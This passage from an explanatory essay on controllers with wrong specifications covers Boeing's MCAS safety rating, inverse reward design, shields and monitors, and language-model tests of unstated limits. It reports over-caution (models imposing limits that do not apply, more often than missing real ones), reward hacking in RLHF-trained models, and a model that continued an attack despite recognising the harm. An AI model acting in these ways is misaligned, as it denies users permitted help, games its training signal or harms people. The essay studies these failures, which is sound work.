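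In its assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", so it did not have to carry out an FMEA or a fault tree analysis. KNKT concluded that an FMEA could have revealed the danger of relying on one sensor. A traditional method might have been enough in this case if the rating had required Boeing to use it.

The rating also set the acceptable failure rate. KNKT estimated that the sensor failed about once in a million flight hours. This met the limit of 1 in 100,000 for a major failure but not the limit of 1 in 10 million for a hazardous one. The estimate is rough because it rests on a single failure in a new fleet. On older 737s, the stall warning activated 25 times in more than 240 million flight hours, mostly because of faulty sensors. That is about once in 10 million hours, close to the stricter limit. KNKT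 argued more convincingly that a hazardous rating would generally have led designers to use two sensors, as Boeing did when it later redesigned MCAS.

Repeating the old simulation with 2.5 degrees might not have exposed the whole problem, because test pilots who expected a fault and faced no other alarms might have coped with the larger movement too. Boeing would also have needed to simulate the faulty sensor, repeated activations and pilots who did not know about MCAS, since it had left the system out of their manual.

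Checking the software against its specification could have revealed a different fault. The MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the alert did not work on the Lion Air aircraft. KNKT found that neither Boeing nor the FAA noticed this before the aircraft entered service. This implementation error made the specification error harder for pilots and maintenance staff to recognise.

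Engineers can reduce the risk of outdated assessments by recording the values and assumptions each assessment depends on. If Boeing had linked the simulator test to the limit of 0.6 degrees, engineers changing the limit would have seen that the test needed repeating. Leveson and Thomas recommend such links from each hazard to the requirements and design decisions that follow from it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly urged the FAA to consider ways of feeding design changes back into the safety analysis throughout certification. Updating assessments takes time, often late in a project, when delays are most expensive. A company that changes its driving software every month has to do this far more often than an aircraft manufacturer.

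## Can a controller be built to tolerate a wrong specification?

Analysis before deployment will miss some errors, and later design changes can introduce more, so engineers have tried to build controllers that do less harm when their specification is wrong. The controller can treat its stated goal as evidence about what the designer wanted. A separate check can block forbidden actions whatever the goal is. The controller can also infer goals and limits by observing people who already do the job well.

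### Treating the stated goal as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should interpret its reward in light of the situations the designer had in mind when writing it. The paper assumes that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, so the reward is good evidence about what the designer wants there but poor evidence about anything that environment lacked.

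Let w̃ be the reward the designer wrote and w a candidate for the true goal. The probability that a designer with goal w would have written w̃ is

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is how well a robot following w̃ would do in the training environment, judged by w. The number β measures the designer's skill. At β = 0 the designer picks rewards at random, and the reward carries no information. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal:

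P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is the prior, the probability of each goal before anyone wrote a reward.

In the paper's example, a robot crosses a map of dirt and grass to reach a target, and the designer forgets that lava exists. The numbers here are invented. Reaching the target earns 10 points, each cell of dirt subtracts 1 and each cell of grass subtracts 3. On the training map, the robot can go around a patch of grass by crossing 8 cells of dirt, or go through it by crossing 4 cells of dirt and 2 of grass. Going around scores 2 and going through scores 0, so the robot goes around.

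Suppose the designer could have written only this reward or one that treats grass like dirt, and that the second would have sent the robot across the grass. If the designer dislikes grass, the written reward leads to a trip worth 2 and the alternative leads to one worth 0. With β = 1, the chance that the designer writes this reward is e²/(e² + e⁰), or 88%. If the designer does not mind grass, the trips are worth 2 and 4, and the chance is e²/(e² + e⁴), or 12%. If the robot starts from even odds, it should therefore be 88% confident that the designer dislikes grass.

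The written reward gives lava a value of zero only because nobody thought about it, so the controller should learn nothing about lava from that value. The training map had no lava, which means that every possible value for it leads to the same behaviour on that map and makes the written reward equally likely.

Now suppose that after deployment, lava fills the two cells where the grass was, and each lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10.

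| Route | Lava is −10 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Around it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that takes the reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that averages over the possible goals also crosses it, because the average value of lava is still zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot choose the route with the best worst-case outcome across the possible goals, and that route goes around the lava.

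They tested this in simulation, on maps that were 5% lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each kind of terrain. It also coped with a second kind of error, in which one sensor read some cells as the target and another read them as grass, by going to a target that both sensors read as one. In a harder version, each cell produced 50 numbers and there was no indicator for lava. The method still worked well when the designers fitted the reward directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

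The method's main weakness is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of "a giant pot of gold". The prior must also include something close to the true goal, which is hard to ensure when nobody knows what the designer forgot. The researchers also did not test the method with human designers. They chose the rewards themselves, some at random, but real designers may make systematic mistakes that the formula for P(w̃ | w) does not describe.

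Worst-case planning also needs a reference point against which to judge scores. If the reference is staying still, a very uncertain robot will not move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results by comparing each route with typical behaviour on the training map, but they expected the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

### What followed inverse reward design

Early successors gave the robot more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment and the robot combines them, so the designer doesn't have to find one reward that works everywhere. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the designer also answers questions. *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation* (2021), a related method that learns from demonstrations, kept a simulated robot entirely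 off dangerous terrain in two of three test scenarios.

More recent work keeps the caution but drops the model of the designer. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy, an existing way of behaving. They assume that the written reward and the true reward have a correlation of r in the situations this policy encounters. They then train a controller to do as well as possible under the worst true reward that fits this assumption. They prove that its true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

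rP − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²)

P is the controller's gain in written reward, χ² measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy, and both rewards are in standard deviations. If r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. If the controller has to depart further to get the same gain, and χ² = 5, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so the controller could be worse than the reference policy.

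In five simulated environments, Liu and colleagues' controllers had better worst-case results than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy but relies on a single written reward. The guarantee covers only controllers that stay within situations the reference policy sometimes encounters. Outside those situations, the correlation gives no information about the true reward, which could be arbitrarily bad. Someone also has to choose r. A higher value makes the controller less cautious and more likely to follow the written reward closely.

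Researchers have applied the same caution to language models, which developers often train on scores from a learned reward model. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes work that reduced reward hacking by scoring each output with several reward models and training on a pessimistic combination of the scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to choosing the best of several answers, and proves that it helps in a simplified setting. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) gives less weight to rewards about which both models and human raters are uncertain. These methods depend on uncertainty being high where the reward is wrong. Reward models trained on the same data can share a mistake, as two Patriot batteries could make the same wrong classification, and when the models agree on a wrong score, these methods can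 treat it as reliable.

Another option is to correct the reward after seeing what it leads to. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with human feedback. In one test, on managing a pandemic, the penalty for critical cases starts out 20 times too small.

### Shields and runtime monitors

A shield is a component that checks each action a controller proposes and blocks or replaces any that would break a formal rule. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that a shield should intervene only when the system would otherwise violate the rule. Because the shield works outside the objective, it acts as a hard constraint rather than a penalty.

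*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a way to build shields automatically from rules in temporal logic. In its experiments, shielded controllers did at least as well as unshielded ones, and most learned better. The main drawback is that engineers need a model of which actions are unsafe in which states.

A shield also has to determine which state the system is in. Suppose a driverless car must pull over when visibility falls below 100 metres, and a runtime monitor enforces this rule using a visibility sensor. The sensor's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 metres. Out of 1,000 drives on bad mornings, 100 take place in dense fog with 80 metres of visibility and 900 in mist with 150 metres. The monitor takes one reading on each drive.

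| Monitor stops the car below | Missed stops in dense fog | Needless stops in mist |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 16 of 100 | 6 of 900 |
| 120 metres | 2 of 100 | 60 of 900 |

The first monitor encodes the written rule exactly but still lets 16 cars continue through dense fog. Raising the threshold stops 14 of those cars but adds 54 needless stops, about four for each missed stop it prevents. A sensor with half the error would do better than either monitor, with about 2 missed stops at the original threshold and almost no needless ones.

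Adding monitors increases false alarms. If a car has 20 independent monitors and each gives a false alarm on 1% of drives, about 18% of drives will have at least one false alarm. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) warn in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that monitoring many measurements can overwhelm engineers with errors. They also note that any method for detecting anomalies relies on someone to specify what counts as an anomaly, so it can miss unintended consequences.

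Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, built a shield that allows for errors in sensing. They tested it on a small simulated robot standing in for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network estimated the robot's position and heading from a camera image, choosing among 15 possible states. The shield used a set of states large enough to contain the true one with a chosen probability, rather than a single best guess, and allowed an action only if it was safe in every state in the set.

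At a probability of 95%, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that assumed the camera was always right. At 99% or more, the robot left the taxiway less often, but the sets grew so large that no action was safe in every state they contained. The robot then got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs. Someone has to specify a fallback for when a system gets stuck, and the Cruise robotaxi's fallback itself caused harm.

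Scarbro and colleagues also proved an upper bound on the overall risk for a system that perceives its state perfectly and never gets stuck. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ, the chance of reaching an unsafe state within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The strictest shield they tested had λ = 10%, which gives a bound of 96% over 30 steps. The real risk may be far lower, but a bound that high guarantees very little. The bound also does not cover a system that relies on a camera.

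Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, take into account that engineers know a sensor's error rates only roughly, from limited data. In their worked example, an action is safe in state 1 but not in state 2, and the shield starts with a probability of 40% to 60% for state 1. The sensor then gives a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. The lowest probability of state 1 consistent with these ranges is

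0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 54%

and the highest is 87%. A shield that requires a probability of at least 50% allows the action, and one that requires 60% blocks it. The designer's choice of threshold therefore decides the matter, as it did with the fog monitor. An older kind of shield avoids that choice by ignoring the probabilities and considering every state that could have produced the readings, but Scarbro and Mangal found that it can block too much to be useful. The version of their own shield that carries a guarantee takes too much computation for the largest models they tried.

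### Learning the rules from demonstrations

People often follow limits they never write down, so a controller might learn those limits by observing people. Shah, Kamath and colleagues tried this on simulated air-combat exercises in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (2019). In each exercise, 18 friendly aircraft fought enemy aircraft and ground defences so that two of the 18 could bomb a target. An expert acting as mission commander judged whether the friendly side had achieved three objectives: gaining air superiority, destroying the target on time, and losing no more than 25% of its aircraft.

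The researchers described each exercise with 11 true-or-false statements, such as "a strike aircraft was fired upon". Their program looked for formulas in temporal logic that separated successes from failures. A formula could require some statements to hold throughout, others to become true eventually, and events to happen in a certain order.

The program learned from 18 of the 24 exercises and predicted the expert's verdicts on the other six, rotating which six were held out. Its F1 scores for the three objectives were 0.674, 0.712 and 0.877. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Neural networks scored between 0.481 and 0.533, but they are a weak comparison because they always predicted the most common verdict.

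The formulas are easy to read, so their mistakes are easy to spot. For the objective of limiting losses, the program correctly inferred that no more than 25% of friendly aircraft could be lost. It also added two unnecessary requirements, that the friendly side shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters and that the strike aircraft release their weapons. Both had usually happened when losses were low. For the objective of destroying the target, it required shooting down every enemy aircraft, which Shah and colleagues say "would seem unnecessary".

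The program's scoring favors such extra conditions. Each one doubles the likelihood of every successful demonstration that meets it, because a stricter formula makes more specific predictions. A condition that happened to hold in ten successes therefore makes the stricter formula 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely, before accounting for the prior. In another experiment on setting a dinner table, one version of the program inferred from 71 demonstrations that the fork must go down before the spoon. People had placed them in that order in all but four of the demonstrations.

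Shah and colleagues note that extra rules about order constrain a task too tightly without causing incorrect behaviour, which is true of forks and spoons. But an unnecessary requirement that something eventually happen gives the controller a new goal. A controller using this formula to limit losses would have to attack the enemy fighters, even if turning back would have kept every friendly aircraft safe. The formulas were used only to judge exercises, not to control aircraft.

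A limit learned from one system can also fail on another. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that such methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than only the states that count as failures. Suppose a learner observes cars approaching a wall at 20 metres per second, with brakes that slow them by 8 metres per second each second. The cars need 25 metres to stop, so the learner infers that a vehicle at that speed must brake at least 25 metres from the wall. A truck that brakes half as hard needs 50 metres, so it would hit the wall if it started braking at the learned limit.

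More demonstrations would help, but they take a lot of effort to collect. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents a method for choosing the most informative ones to request. In four simulated tasks, the method in *ILCL* (2025) learned rules about timing and order from demonstrations, then used them to train controllers in new environments.

### A hazard nobody listed

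Suppose a storm brings down a power cable across a road, and nobody involved in designing a driverless car ever considered cables.

Inverse reward design would help if the cable produced sensor readings unlike any from training. The value of driving over it would be uncertain, and a cautious car would go around or stop. But if the car's classifier labelled the cable as a crack in the road, the uncertainty would disappear and the car would drive on.

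A shield with a list of forbidden objects would let the car drive over the unlisted cable, while one that allowed driving only over listed surfaces would stop it, provided that the sensors did not mistake the cable for one of those surfaces. The second shield would also stop the car for harmless objects, such as a flattened cardboard box.

A car that learned from demonstrations would avoid the cable only if some driver had steered around one and the learner could represent cables. The air-combat program could not have learned that pilots were avoiding a village, because none of its 11 statements mentioned villages.

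### Can language models supply the missing limits?

Most people would keep away from the cable without being told to. Language models might do the same because they have learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and Nay's proposal to give them broad legal standards depends on this. His example is a financial adviser told to maximise a client's expected wealth at retirement. It would choose very risky investments unless it also inferred that the client wants to be sure of affording necessities.

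*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks with unstated requirements. A user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space, expecting it to spare active projects and files with no backup. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of tasks and, on average, 72.7% of a task's requirements. On tasks that risked irreversible harm, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 50%.

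These rates understate how well the models would do in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model had failed it, and did not let the agents ask questions. Many of the partial failures came from agents that acted without checking available information, such as the user's calendar. Those agents may have had the relevant common sense but lacked the facts they needed to apply it.

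A test that contains only hidden limits also rewards a model for always being cautious. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a question that circulated online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most models recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. But a model that answers "drive" may favour driving in general rather than recognise that the car is needed. One can check this by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car.

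Li and colleagues wrote 100 such pairs, changing a word or two so that the limit no longer applied, such as by replacing a heavy couch with a lamp. The table shows how often the human raters and a few of the ten models chose the action that the limit would require.

| | Limit applies | Limit does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
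| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

All ten models applied limits that did not exist more often than they missed real ones. The human figures are somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters mostly agreed. A prompt that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9 points on a separate set of questions did not make it better at telling the paired cases apart.

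Developers have since released stronger models than those in either study, so the exact rates are probably out of date. Better common sense would not be enough, since Mythos 5 continued its attack in tests where it recognised the harm when asked separately.

### What caution costs

Caution makes each of these designs perform worse in some situations. The cautious robot walks past gold, the shielded one gets stuck, the learned formula requires unnecessary fighting, and the language model prohibits anyone from carrying a lamp. Whether the caution is worthwhile depends on how likely the hazard is. On the lava map, the detour saves 16 points if the unknown terrain is worth −10 per cell and loses 4 if it is harmless. If those are the only possibilities, the comparison used earlier for floodwater favors the detour when the probability of harm is above 4/(4 + 16), or 20%.

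Worst-case planning ignores that probability, so in principle the robot would take the detour even if the chance of harm were one in a million. In practice, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot considers only a random sample of possible goals. A sample of 1,000 will almost certainly include a harmful value that has a probability of 1%, but will almost certainly miss one that has a probability of one in a million. The sample size therefore partly determines how cautious the robot is.

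Needless caution can also lead people to weaken a safeguard, as Uber did when it delayed its test cars' emergency braking. If a monitor stops a car 60 times unnecessarily, people may soon relax its setting.

A robot can often do better by asking a person than by guessing. If the robot could find out what the lava was worth before choosing a route, it would score 2, 6 or 26, an average of 11.3. It would score 6 on average by always crossing and 2 by always going around. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such questions to be key to handling misstated goals. But asking helps only if the robot recognises that it is uncertain and someone answers correctly and in time. Waymo's car in Austin asked a remote worker about the school bus, and the worker gave the wrong answer.
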